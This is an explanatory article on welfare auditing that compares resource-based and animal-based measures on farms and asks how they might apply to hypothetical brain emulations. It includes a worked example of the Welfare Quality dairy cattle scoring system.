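# Resource-based and outcome-based welfare measures in audits of emulated minds

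## What a welfare audit checks, and what a brain emulation is

A welfare audit checks a farm, or any other place where people keep animals, against a stated standard and ends in a verdict, such as pass, fail or a grade. Suppose the standard requires that dairy cows not go thirsty. An auditor can count the drinkers in the barn or look at the cows for signs of thirst. Counting is quick, and two auditors will seldom get different totals. But a cow can go thirsty in a barn with plenty of drinkers. Hewitt and Small (2021), in *Welfare of Farmed Crocodilians*, note that animals become thirsty when water is absent, out of reach, insufficient or too poor in quality.

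A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's components and causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Any water it has consists of code, so anyone who can read the code can state exactly what the emulation gets. It is much harder to determine whether it ever feels thirst. No established welfare audit for emulations exists, and the nearest precedent is farm auditing. *The Use of the General Animal-Based Measures Codified Terms* (Brscic, Contiero and colleagues, 2021) dates the first farm assessment schemes to the 1990s.

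### Kinds of measure

A resource measure checks what is available to the subject, such as space, bedding, food or water. Farm auditors also call it a resource-based or input measure. A management measure checks what keepers do, such as how they handle the animals or whether they give pain relief during a painful procedure. Both concern inputs, so it is convenient to count management measures as resource measures unless the difference matters.

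An outcome measure assesses the subject's own condition or behaviour. Farm auditors call it an animal-based measure. The European Food Safety Authority, as reported by Brscic and colleagues, defines it as any response of an animal, or effect on an animal, that is used to assess its welfare. This includes injuries from a single event as well as body condition, which develops over months of feeding. The assessor may examine the animal or use records, such as the number of deaths on the farm. To find out whether cows can rest comfortably, for example, an assessor can use a resource measure, such as the size and softness of the cubicles, or an outcome measure, such as how long the cows take to lie down.

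Auditors use both resource and outcome measures to assess the subject's welfare state, meaning how well or badly its life is going for it at a given time, including what it feels. Resource measures provide evidence of risk to that state. *Application of the Five Domains model to food chain management* (Beausoleil, Swanson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pen with a sharp corner. The corner makes injury more likely for every animal in the pen, but an assessor who has seen no injuries should not conclude that the animals are in pain. Outcome measures are more direct evidence because they concern what has actually happened to the animal. Even so, Beausoleil and colleagues hold that nobody can directly observe or measure any animal's feelings, so an assessor has to infer them from the signs.

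A good welfare measure is valid, reliable and feasible. Validity is how well it tracks the welfare state it is meant to track. Reliability is how closely results agree between assessors or repeated visits. Feasibility is whether anyone can take the measure with the time, skill and money available. A measure can do well on one property and badly on another, as Hewitt and Small found when they asked experts to score 48 possible outcome measures for farmed crocodiles and alligators. The 28 who replied gave the death rate, as a sign of disease, 96% of the maximum score for validity and 92% for feasibility. Spotting runts scored just as high for feasibility but under 70% for validity, because crocodiles grow up stunted for many reasons. The experts accepted stress hormone tests as valid, but the tests are hard to carry out because drawing blood means catching and restraining the crocodile, which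 is itself stressful. The scores are expert opinion, not results from farm trials, and the study left reliability for later work.

The Five Freedoms, the best-known statement of what farm animals are owed, already separate outcomes from provisions. Each freedom comes with a provision, which is practical advice on how to secure it. The freedoms grew out of the work of a British government committee in 1965, and the Farm Animal Welfare Council, a later advisory body, gave them their current form.

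| Freedom | Provision |
|---|---|
| From hunger and thirst | Ready access to fresh water and a diet that keeps the animal healthy |
| From discomfort | A suitable environment, with shelter and a comfortable place to rest |
| From pain, injury or disease | Prevention, or rapid diagnosis and treatment |
| To express normal behaviour | Enough space, proper facilities and company of the animal's own kind |
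| From fear and distress | Conditions and treatment that avoid mental suffering |

Freedom from thirst is an outcome, and ready access to water is a resource. An auditor could check most of the provisions in the right-hand column by inspecting the building and the keeper's records. The exception is the provision against fear and distress, which calls for conditions that avoid mental suffering. An auditor can identify those conditions only by their effects on animals. Anyone who writes a resource standard therefore relies on earlier outcome evidence, whether or not the standard mentions it.

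The Five Domains model, which scientists in New Zealand first published in 1994, makes this dependence explicit. Assessors sort evidence under nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions, and from that evidence they cautiously infer the animal's mental experiences, which form the fifth domain. The model also covers pleasant experiences and degrees of good and bad welfare, whereas the Freedoms describe ideal states, most of them the absence of something unpleasant.

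### What an emulation consists of

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations by how they produce their outputs. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while an emulation must do so by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just as the diarist did, but if a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The distinction matters to a welfare auditor because a simulation could show all the behaviour of a thirsty animal without any of the mechanisms that make an animal thirsty.

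An emulation is built on a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes how an international team made the largest whole-brain map so far. The team cut the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly into extremely thin slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. They then traced each cell from slice to slice using software and a great deal of manual correction. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of work.

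Simulating a brain from its wiring map also requires a neuron model, a rule for how each cell responds to its inputs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains the usual choice, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up its inputs while the total gradually decays, and sends a pulse to downstream cells whenever the total crosses a threshold. The wiring map supplies the connections. In the simplest models, the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* has strength *w* × *A*<sub>ij</sub>, where *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of contacts from *j* to *i*, negative if *j* is inhibitory, and *w* is one constant for the whole brain. Mineault describes a 2024 fly model that worked this way. Its builders gave every neuron identical properties and found *w* by trial and error, and the model still produced simple behaviours.

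It is surprising that such a crude recipe works at all, given how much the map lacks. The map gives the number of contacts between two cells but not the exact strength of each contact, its delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that shift whole circuits from one mode to another. This omission matters a lot for welfare, because states like hunger and arousal depend on neuromodulators.

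A brain also needs something to sense and something to move. The virtual body has simulated joints, muscles or motors, and sense organs, and it sits in a virtual environment with surfaces, objects and physics. The interface is the set of rules that turn virtual events into activity in the emulation's sensory neurons, and the emulation's neural output into movement. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's account of building one such system, divides this cycle of sensing and movement into four steps.

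1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust settling on the fly's antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model updates its activity.
3. The software reads a few output neurons and converts their firing into commands to the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

The cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. The Eon team set by hand how strongly a given amount of dust excites a given neuron and how sharply a given neuron's firing turns the body. The team calls these choices somewhat arbitrary.

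Fidelity is how closely an emulation reproduces the original brain in structure, activity and behaviour. Researchers can test fidelity by comparing the model's activity with recordings they did not use to build it, or by putting the model in a body and comparing its behaviour with the animal's. A model may do well on one test and badly on the other.

### The state of the field at the end of 2026

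Nobody has emulated the brain of a mouse, a human or any other mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all of them. The best work is on very small animals. For the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, researchers have combined models of the nervous system, body and surroundings into a simulated worm that crawls in a realistic zigzag. Whole-brain models of the fruit fly have correctly predicted how particular circuits respond during feeding and grooming. For larval zebrafish, the wiring map is nearly ready, and models of single circuits reproduce some eye and swimming movements.

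Even the fly models are far from reproducing a fly. In September 2026, enthusiasts used the new male map to make virtual flies play video games, and some onlookers worried that people were torturing the flies. Mineault examined the demonstrations with public code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" and added that the virtual brains are not conscious. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceding that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

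Mammal brains are much harder to emulate. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons. In a similar volume of human cortex, proofreaders had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Engineers have run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but these were tests of computing capacity that used simplified neurons and did not reproduce a real person's wiring. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from some 100 people. These scans cannot pick out single neurons, so the finished model would be a simulation in the sense above, however well it predicted the scans.

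The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that animals with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated this decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It identifies a shortage of good experimental data, more than computing power, as the main obstacle. If the forecast holds, the first serious candidates for an audit will be insects and small fish. This is a problem because Beausoleil and colleagues consider the evidence on living insects too limited to support a welfare assessment, whereas most jurisdictions accept that mammals and birds have feelings. An audit of an emulated mammal is still hypothetical, and lessons from farm audits apply to it only by inference.

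### From the water to the drinking

The chain from what a subject gets to what it does has five stages: the specified environment, the signal that reaches the sensory neurons, the brain state, the experience, and the behaviour. The table shows thirst at each stage in a cow and in an imagined emulation of one.

| Link | Living cow | Emulated cow | Measure an auditor can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified environment | Drinkers, flow of water, room to reach it | The code that defines a water source | Resource measure |
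| Signal to the sensory neurons | Wetness and taste in the mouth | Activity that the interface sends to the matching simulated neurons | On a farm, none; in an emulation, a reading of the interface and its signals |
| Brain state | Activity in the circuits that govern drinking | Stored values for the simulated neurons | On a farm, almost none; in an emulation, a brain-state measure |
| Experience | Feeling thirsty, or not | The same, if it feels anything | None; the auditor infers it |
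| Behaviour | Drinking, or crowding at the trough | Movements of the virtual body | Outcome measure |

A brain-state measure is an outcome measure taken from simulated neural activity instead of behaviour. Farm auditors have no real equivalent, since nobody can record a cow's whole brain, and it is the most obvious advantage an auditor of emulations would have. The signal to the sensory neurons falls between resource and outcome measures, because the keepers provide the rules of the interface but the activity those rules produce is part of the emulation's own condition.

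The chain is simplified in two ways. Behaviour also changes the environment, so the chain is really a loop. Placing experience before behaviour also leaves open whether feelings cause actions or only accompany the brain activity that does. Bodily signs, on which farm auditors rely heavily, are harder to place in the chain for an emulation than for a cow. A cow's wound is an outcome that nobody designed, but a virtual body can have a wound only if a programmer made that possible, and the wound hurts only if the interface passes a signal to the emulated brain.

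In a barn, the auditor knows each of these links imperfectly and uses one to compensate for the weakness of another. With an emulation, the auditor can know the environment completely and keep a full record of the signals, brain activity and movements, yet still be unable to establish whether there is any experience at all. Should the audit then rely on the resources provided, which the auditor can verify exactly, or on the brain and behaviour, which are closer to the experience but require interpretation?

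## Why farm auditors turned from resources to the animals themselves

Farm auditors have had to choose between resource-based and outcome-based measures for decades, with much less exact knowledge of the environment than auditors of emulated minds would have. The scientists who advise them have mostly favoured outcome-based measures. Their argument has four steps.

1. Welfare is a state of the animal, not of the building.
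2. The same resources affect different animals differently.
3. Resources therefore indicate risk, not welfare itself.
4. Outcome measures reflect the combined effect of housing, feed and care, so they are better evidence of welfare.

A lame animal with an infectious disease will feel unwell even in the best possible environment (Czycholl, Büttner and colleagues, *Review of the assessment of animal welfare*, 2015). Resources also interact with each other and with the animal. An animal's response to its housing can depend on its age or stage of lactation, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Statement on the use of animal-based measures* (2012).

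How much the second step matters depends on how well resources predict outcomes, which is an empirical question. If a resource predicted an outcome perfectly, an auditor would lose nothing by measuring the resource. EFSA accepts that some resources come close and gives the example of water, whose supply correlates well with how thirsty the animals are.

The fourth step needs evidence too. An auditor can see that a cow limps, but someone had to show that limping indicates pain. Knierim and Winckler (2009), in *On-farm welfare assessment in cattle*, cite researchers who used local anaesthetic to show that pain causes most abnormal gaits. In 2009, the case for the validity of most other outcome measures in cattle still rested on expert judgement.

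Some outcomes are ambiguous, such as how often cows lick each other. Knierim and Winckler report that tethered cows did this 1.10 times per animal per hour, against 0.31 times for cows that could walk around. Licking may be a way to ease tension between animals that cannot get away from each other. But a cow often half closes her eyes while being licked, as if she enjoys it, so frequent licking can also look like a sign of a contented herd.

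### From checklists to EFSA's 2012 statement

Early schemes relied mostly on measures of resources. Inspectors in Austria used the Animal Needs Index, which dates from 1985, to score each farm on freedom of movement, social contact, flooring, light and air, and care. A farm that met the minimum in every area could offset a low score in one with a high score in another. The index was practical, but critics objected that it included too few measures of the animals themselves.

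The British label Freedom Food certified farms with checklists of only resource measures. Around 2000, Czycholl and colleagues write, the people behind the label decided this method was outdated. They worked with the University of Bristol on an audit in which assessors observed behaviour and examined a sample of animals. The assessors reported the percentage of animals with each problem and compared it with a threshold. Welfare Quality, a large European research project that ran from 2004 to 2009, took this approach further. About two-thirds of the measures in its cattle protocol are outcome measures.

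By 2012 EFSA was calling animal-based measures "the most appropriate indicators of animal welfare". But it still thought farmers and regulators needed resource and management measures to reduce the risk of poor welfare, and outcome measures to monitor the welfare that results. EFSA compared outcome measures to diagnostic tests, which can miss a disease or raise a false alarm. It also allowed assessors to record a resource instead of an outcome if the two correlate well enough and the resource is much easier to measure.

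At the time, nobody knew how often that condition held. EFSA found that researchers had collected too little standardised data to tell how strongly particular resources affect particular outcomes.

### How well resources predict outcomes

One study of this question covered 80 Austrian dairy herds of 21 to 55 cows, all in barns where the cows walked freely and lay down in cubicles. The researchers recorded the housing, the management and the relationship between the cows and their keepers, as well as outcomes including lameness, leg injuries and aggression between cows. They then built regression trees to predict the outcomes from the other records. A regression tree sorts farms into groups with a series of questions, such as whether the cubicles are wider than a certain value, and predicts the average outcome for each group.

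A tree can fit the farms it was built on very well and still do badly on other farms, because it also fits chance patterns in the original farms' data. The researchers therefore cross-validated their trees, building them on some of the farms and testing them on the rest.

| Outcome | Variation explained on the same farms | Variation explained in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Lameness | 62% | 31% |
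| Injuries to the hock | 77% | 44% |
| Injuries to the front knee | 58% | 33% |
| Aggression between cows | 69% | 25% |

The right-hand column is relevant to auditors, who must judge farms outside the study. Even detailed records of housing and management left more than half of the variation in every outcome unexplained. The researchers advised against replacing the outcome measures.

Besides differences between animals, some of the unexplained variation may come from resources that the researchers recorded roughly or not at all, and some from errors in scoring the cows. An auditor who could read the whole environment from code would have a complete record of resources, but the variation from individual differences and scoring errors would remain.

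A Dutch team was more optimistic about replacing the slow outcome measures in the Welfare Quality protocol with quick measurements of the barn. In *A New, Practical Animal Welfare Assessment for Dairy Farmers*, Van Eerdenburg, Di Giacinto and colleagues (2021) tried to find out which ones could be replaced. Vets at four practices rated their clients' farms as good, average or bad, and the team picked 20 farms from each group. Trained assessors carried out the full protocol on all 60 farms, and the team looked for correlations between the results and features of the barn.

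The width of the cubicles accounted for 63% of the variation in how often cows bumped into the dividers, which makes sense because a cow in a narrow cubicle has less room to avoid them. The distance from the neck rail to the kerb accounted for only 24% of the variation in how long cows took to lie down, and this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The softness of the bedding had a correlation of 0.23 with the overall housing score, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

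The team's new protocol replaced the long behavioural observations and takes about an hour and a half on a farm with 100 cows. Assessors still check lameness, skin injuries, body condition and disease. They also test how closely a person can approach the cows, an outcome measure that replaced the observation of social behaviour. The Dutch results therefore support replacing some outcome measures, mainly those that depend directly on the shape of a cubicle. The correlations come from the same 60 farms on which the team then used the new protocol, and the Austrian figures show how much such correlations can weaken on other farms.

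Pig farms show a similar pattern. *Towards a 'Good Life' for Farm Animals* (Edgar, Mullan and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier pilot in which researchers graded 15 pig farms on six aspects of husbandry, including floor space, physical comfort and tail docking. Each aspect had five tiers, with higher tiers for better provision. Some outcomes improved with the tier, but farms in the same tier differed so much in their outcomes that the researchers thought an accurate assessment needed both resource-based and outcome-based measures. Fifteen farms is a small sample, especially when split among five tiers.

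In the studies above, researchers used outcomes as the standard for judging resources. A Danish study gives some reason to doubt that standard. Michelsen, Hakansson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying areas of animal welfare concern in different production stages*, assessed 21 farms, using 20 to 29 measures for each of four groups: pregnant sows, nursing sows, piglets and growing pigs. Up to 26 experts scored every possible finding from 0 to 100, where 50 was the lowest acceptable score. On one farm, 37% of the pregnant sows were clean enough to score 100. Another 43% had dung on 10 to 30% of their bodies, which scored 45, and 20% had more than that, which scored 30. The farm's score for dung was therefore

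0.37 × 100 + 0.43 × 45 + 0.20 × 30 ≈ 62.

The team then ranked the farms from lowest to highest total score. Along this ranking, the average for outcome measures, among which the team counted castration and tail docking, stayed at about 90, while the average for resource measures rose from about 60 to about 70. Across the four groups, the median farm scored below 50 on 24 measures, of which 23 concerned resources or management and one concerned sores on the piglets' front knees.

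The pigs may have been coping well with small pens and hard floors, or the outcome measures may have missed the harm. Few of the measures concerned behaviour, and assessors counted a pregnant sow as lame only if she put minimal weight on a leg or could not walk. Sows are highly motivated to build a nest before giving birth, but every nursing sow in the study was in a crate, where she could not build one. A check for wounds or disease would not reveal her frustration.

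The experts may also have been too strict about some resources. They wanted no more than ten growing pigs per drinker, for instance, but Michelsen and colleagues found little research for or against such a limit. Their study shows that the two kinds of measure can rate the same farms very differently, but not which is more accurate. The sample was also far from random, since only 17% of the farms the team first selected agreed to take part.

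### The case for resource measures

Resource measures are usually more reliable than animal-based ones. The width of a cubicle does not change between morning and evening, and two people with tape measures should agree on it. The exceptions are mostly management measures. An auditor can see that a pig has lost its tail, but has to take the farmer's word that it was given pain relief. In the Danish study, assessors checked whether the pens had sprinklers to cool the pigs but not whether the sprinklers worked.

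A keeper can also act directly on a resource measure. A farmer who learns that the cubicles are ten centimetres too narrow knows how to fix the problem and can check the result without an auditor, but one who learns that a fifth of the herd is lame still has to find out why. Collins and Part (2013) write in *Modelling Farm Animal Welfare* that outcome measures in general cannot conclusively identify the causes of poor welfare on their own. For lameness, EFSA advises scoring how the cows walk, changing a likely cause such as the floor, and scoring them again. This works, but it takes time, and the cows may stay lame if the first guess is wrong.

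Resource measures can also give warning before any animal is harmed. An auditor who finds a sharp corner in a pen can have it removed, whereas a count of wounds can reveal the problem only after an animal has been injured. Some outcome measures give early warning too, but only once something has begun to affect the animal. EFSA mentions that a high cell count in milk can precede visible udder disease, and that cows that lie down for longer than usual may be about to go lame.

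Resources are also useful for assessing good experiences. In 2013, Edgar and colleagues accepted an earlier judgement that no feasible outcome measure of good welfare yet existed, so they set out three tiers of provision for laying hens above the legal minimum. For resting, the law requires a comfortable area, and the lowest tier adds a choice of floor materials or perches. The middle tier requires a choice of both, and the highest adds a deeper floor covering. The tiers are based on expert opinion and research into what hens prefer, so the hens' behaviour still matters, but an auditor can apply them without judging whether a hen is enjoying herself.

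Even researchers who set out to use outcome measures may have to rely on resource measures. In *Using the Welfare Quality® framework to develop a welfare assessment protocol*, Mc Gill, Bueno and Anderson (2025) designed an assessment for captive chimpanzees and aimed to include as many outcome measures as possible. Slightly more than half of the 101 candidate measures they found in the literature were outcome measures, but 16 of the 30 they selected are resource measures. They found no practical outcome measure for thirst, because testing for dehydration means taking blood. Instead, the assessor checks that water is always available, that there are enough water points and that they are clean.

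### What it costs to examine the animals

Outcome measures take a lot of time. Knierim and Winckler worked out how long one assessor needs to carry out the Welfare Quality protocol on a herd of 60 dairy cows.

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Watching social behaviour, resting, coughing and sneezing | 143 |
| Examining 37 cows for dirt, body condition, injuries and similar signs | 111 |
| Testing how close 37 cows let a person come | 37 |
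| Judging the general mood of the herd | 25 |
| Checking resources and management | 15 |

The visit takes about five and a half hours in total. Resource and management measures make up a third of the protocol but take less than 5% of the time. For a herd of 200 cows, the visit takes nearly eight hours. Assessors may be able to shorten it by examining fewer animals. When van Eerdenburg and colleagues left half the examined cows out of their calculations, the scores for lameness, skin injuries and disease changed by less than 10% on average.

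Agreement between assessors is a more serious problem. Researchers often measure it with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the proportion of animals on which the assessors agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the proportion expected by chance. Many researchers treat 0.4 as the lowest acceptable kappa. Knierim and Winckler show that two assessors can reach this value and still disagree about many animals. Suppose both assess the same 100 cows. One calls 50 of them lame, and the other calls those 50 and another 30 lame. They agree on 70 cows, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.7. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 of the cows, so kappa is 0.4. A farm could easily pass with one assessor and fail with the other. Knierim and Winckler argue that certification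 needs stricter limits, because a farmer's income may depend on the result.

Training usually helps, although some people remain better at scoring than others. Simpler categories help too. When researchers merged a five-point lameness scale into "lame" and "not lame", one version of kappa rose by as much as 0.3. But the assessor then no longer distinguishes a slight limp from a severe one. The Danish protocol had a similar problem because it counted moderately lame sows as sound.

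Results also vary from one visit to the next. Knierim and Winckler describe 18 beef farms where observers counted licking on three days over several months. A scheme with a limit of one lick per animal per hour would have misclassified half of the farms on at least one visit. The weather or a few new animals in the group might change the count that much. Many measures also varied on eight dairy farms that assessors visited five times, but a single visit usually gave a fair idea of a farm's average for lameness and hock injuries. Play is a widely accepted sign of good welfare, but adult cattle play so rarely that an auditor would probably miss it.

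Much of this trouble arises because one person has only a few hours to watch a herd. Knierim and Winckler hoped that automatic recording, such as motion sensors or video analysis, would help. It would save time and capture rare events, but someone would still have to decide what the recorded behaviour means.

### Whether auditing outcomes improves them

An audit of outcomes is more useful if it leads to better outcomes. Feather loss in laying hens would be a good test, because assessors can see it on the bird and farmers can try to reduce it. AssureWel, a British project of the University of Bristol, the Soil Association and the animal charity RSPCA, worked on welfare assessment for schemes that certify farms. Edgar and colleagues consulted people from AssureWel on whether their tiers for hens were practical, but did not evaluate the project's effect on feather loss. A convincing test would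 compare feather loss before and after such audits began, and include similar farms that had no audits.

The Dutch dairy study is a before-and-after comparison, though not of outcomes alone. Van Eerdenburg and colleagues assessed the farms twice a year, advised the farmers and held meetings to discuss the results. In April 2013, 23 of 59 farms fell into the lowest class under the new protocol. Two years later none did, and the number in the second-best class had risen from 6 to 38. Farms that moved up a class had made more improvements than farms that did not.

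The average health score, which covers lameness, injuries and disease, did not improve. It was 43 at the start and 42 at the end. The gains came in feeding, housing and behaviour. These scores depend partly on resources such as water supply, cubicle size and access to the outdoors, so a farmer could raise them without any change in the cows. The team also described no comparison group, so the study cannot separate the effect of the assessments from the effects of the advice or of other changes on Dutch farms. It is stronger evidence that audits with advice lead farmers to change their barns than that such audits make cows healthier.

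### What EU law measures

European law has moved towards outcome measures more slowly than the research. The EU's animal welfare strategy for 2012 to 2015 promised only to consider scientifically validated outcome indicators "when necessary", to complement rules about what farmers must provide. According to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026), the European Commission announced in July 2026 that new welfare rules for laying hens and meat chickens would come by the end of the year, and rules for pigs by July 2027. On 25 November the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by missing a 2023 deadline for proposing a ban on cages and not setting a new timetable.

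A draft of the poultry rules leaked that month. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) lists its main provisions. Existing egg farms would have 12 years to give up cages, hatcheries would have to stop routinely killing male chicks, and imported poultry would have to meet comparable standards. The ban on cages is a resource rule and the ban on killing chicks is a management rule. FarmingUK mentions no outcome indicators, such as a limit on feather loss or broken bones. The Commission could still change the text before presenting the proposal, which FarmingUK expects on 9 December 2026, so it is uncertain whether the new law will include such indicators.

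## How Welfare Quality turns measurements into a grade

A law or label based on outcome measures needs a rule for combining them into one verdict. Welfare Quality's *Assessment protocol for cattle* (2009) contains such a rule, and certifiers in Spain and Finland have used the project's protocols to approve farms. For dairy cows, the protocol combines about 30 measures into 12 criteria, the criteria into four principles, and the principles into one of four grades. Published counts range from 33 to 63 measures, depending on how finely they are divided.

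The table lists the criteria and what an assessor might find for each on an invented farm with 100 cows in a cubicle barn. The last column gives the score the protocol's formulas produce from each finding.

| Principle | Criterion | Kind of measure | Finding on the invented farm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | No prolonged hunger | Outcome | 5% of cows very lean | 66 |
| | No prolonged thirst | Resource | Two clean troughs, 3.9 metres in total | 3 |
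| Good housing | Comfort when resting | Outcome | 6 seconds to lie down, few collisions with the cubicle, many dirty cows | 45 |
| | Comfortable temperature | None | No measure for dairy cows yet | – |
| | Ease of movement | Resource | No tethering | 100 |
| Good health | No injuries | Outcome | 25% moderately lame, 25% severely lame; 50% with wounds or swellings, another 15% with only bald patches | 19 |
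| | No disease | Outcome | Signs of udder infection in 20%, no other signs of disease | 65 |
| | No pain from procedures | Management | Farmer burns off calves' horn buds, using an anaesthetic | 52 |
| Appropriate behaviour | Social behaviour | Outcome | 0.5 head butts and 0.4 displacements per cow per hour | 69 |
| | Other behaviour | Resource | At least 6 hours at pasture on 40% of days | 63 |
| | Relationship with people | Outcome | 25% let a person touch them, 15% back away at more than a metre | 39 |
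| | Positive emotional state | Outcome | General mood slightly better than neutral | 53 |

Welfare Quality used resource or management measures only where no outcome measure was valid, reliable and feasible enough. Four of the 11 criteria that assessors can score for dairy cows depend entirely on such measures, and thirst is the clearest case. The protocol gives the example of pigs, in which observers can detect signs of dehydration only in extreme cases. Because blood tests are too invasive for farm visits, de Graaf, Ampe and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores to changing values*, suggest developing a test of how much animals choose to drink, which researchers have tried with chickens. They also knew of no study that had tested whether drinkers are a valid measure of thirst in cows, although EFSA considers the two well correlated.

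### Scoring the criteria

A criterion score of 0 means the worst situation on any farm, 50 means one that is neither good nor bad, and 100 means one that nobody could improve. *Evaluating results of the welfare quality multi-criteria evaluation model* (de Vries, Bokkers and colleagues, 2013) reports that the designers fitted their formulas to the judgements of 13 animal scientists, who scored sets of real and imaginary farms. The formulas are of three main types.

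For thirst, the assessor follows a decision tree. The supply is sufficient if there is one water bowl for every 10 cows or 6 centimetres of trough per cow. It is partly sufficient with one bowl for every 15 cows or 4 centimetres per cow. A drinker that works badly or fills too slowly counts for half.

| Supply | Clean, each cow can reach two drinkers | Clean, each cow can reach only one | Dirty |
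|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 100 | 60 | 32 |
| Partly sufficient | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Insufficient | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The invented farm has 3.9 centimetres of trough per cow. This is just short of partly sufficient, so it scores 3.

For lameness, the assessor first calculates an index in which a severely lame cow counts three and a half times as much as a moderately lame one:

*I* = 100 − (2 × % moderately lame + 7 × % severely lame) / 7

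On the invented farm this gives 100 − (50 + 175) / 7 ≈ 67.9. A curve then converts the index into a score. For any index below 78, the score is

0.0750 *I* − 0.0000242 *I*² + 0.0000450 *I*³,

which here comes to 19. Above 78 a different set of coefficients applies, and the curve is much steeper. A herd with 10% severely lame cows and no others lame has an index of 90 but a score of only 47. The curve has this shape because the experts marked a herd down heavily for its first lame cows and less for each additional one. A similar formula gives the invented farm 19 for skin damage as well, so its score for injuries is 19.

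The disease score is based on warnings and alarms. Each health problem has an alarm level, above which the farm needs a health plan, and a warning level half as high. A warning counts as 1 and an alarm as 3, so the maximum for the eight groups of problems is 24. The alarm level for udder infection is 17.5% of cows, so the invented farm has one alarm. Its index is 100 − 100 × 3/24 = 87.5, which another curve converts to a score of 65. The score would still be 65 if half the cows had infected udders, a weakness that Lardy, Botreau and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows*.

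### Limiting compensation with the Choquet integral

The next step combines the criterion scores into a score for each principle. A simple average would let a farm make up for thirsty cows by feeding them well. The protocol instead uses the Choquet integral, which starts from the lowest score and adds only part of the amount by which the other scores exceed it. For two criteria the formula is

principle score = lower score + *µ* × (higher score − lower score),

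where *µ* is a number between 0 and 1, called the capacity of the criterion with the higher score. If *µ* were 0, the higher score would not help at all. If it were 1, the lower score would do no harm.

Good feeding has a capacity of 0.12 for hunger and 0.27 for thirst. Suppose a farm scores 75 for hunger and 25 for thirst. Its score for good feeding is 25 + 0.12 × 50 = 31, whereas the average would be 50. If the two scores change places, the result is 25 + 0.27 × 50 ≈ 39. The first farm does worse because the experts considered thirst more important than hunger. The invented farm gets

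3 + 0.12 × (66 − 3) ≈ 11.

With three criteria, the calculation climbs from the lowest score to the highest in two steps. If the scores in ascending order are *a*, *b* and *c*, then

principle score = *a* + *µ*<sub>bc</sub> × (*b* − *a*) + *µ*<sub>c</sub> × (*c* − *b*).

Here *µ*<sub>bc</sub> is the capacity of the two better criteria together, and *µ*<sub>c</sub> is the capacity of the best one alone. For good health on the invented farm, both capacities happen to be 0.24, so the score is 19 + 0.24 × (52 − 19) + 0.24 × (65 − 52) ≈ 30.

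Good housing scores 65. The missing temperature score is replaced by the higher of the other two criterion scores, here the full 100 for ease of movement. Appropriate behaviour scores 48.

The integral limits compensation but does not prevent it. De Vries and colleagues give the example of a herd in which 48% of the cows were moderately lame and 29% severely lame. The herd scored 14 for injuries, but its scores of 65 for disease and 52 for pain raised its good health score to 26, high enough for the second-best grade.

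### From four principles to one grade

A farm receives the highest grade whose two conditions it meets.

| Grade | Score to exceed on all four principles | Score to exceed on some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 55 | 80 on two |
| Enhanced | 20 | 55 on two |
| Acceptable | 10 | 20 on three |
| Not classified | Fails the conditions above | – |

The protocol allows a margin of five points, so a score of 50, for example, does not count as significantly lower than 55. To apply this margin, de Graaf and colleagues lowered every limit by five points, while de Vries and colleagues used the limits unchanged from the table.

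These conditions are partly a compromise with what farms can achieve. In *Overall assessment of animal welfare*, Botreau, Veissier and Perny (2009) describe five sets of conditions that the project tried on 69 dairy farms in Austria, Germany and Italy. When a farm had to reach the main limit for a grade on all four principles, about half of the farms were not classified. The set the project adopted left 14% not classified and put 67% in the acceptable grade. It also agreed better than the stricter sets with the general impressions of the people who had visited the farms. No farm was graded excellent, which the designers thought reasonable given how common lameness, injuries and disease were.

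The invented farm scores 11 for feeding, 65 for housing, 30 for health and 48 for behaviour. It is graded acceptable because it scores above 10 on every principle and above 20 on three of them. Its feeding score is too low for the enhanced grade, even with the margin.

### Ten more centimetres of trough

If the farmer makes each of the two troughs 5 centimetres longer and changes nothing else, the herd will have 4 centimetres of trough per cow, which counts as partly sufficient.

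| Troughs | Thirst | Good feeding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 metres, clean | 3 | 11 | Acceptable |
| 4.0 metres, clean | 60 | 61 | Enhanced |
| 4.0 metres, dirty | 20 | 26 | Acceptable |
| 6.0 metres, clean | 100 | 75 | Enhanced |

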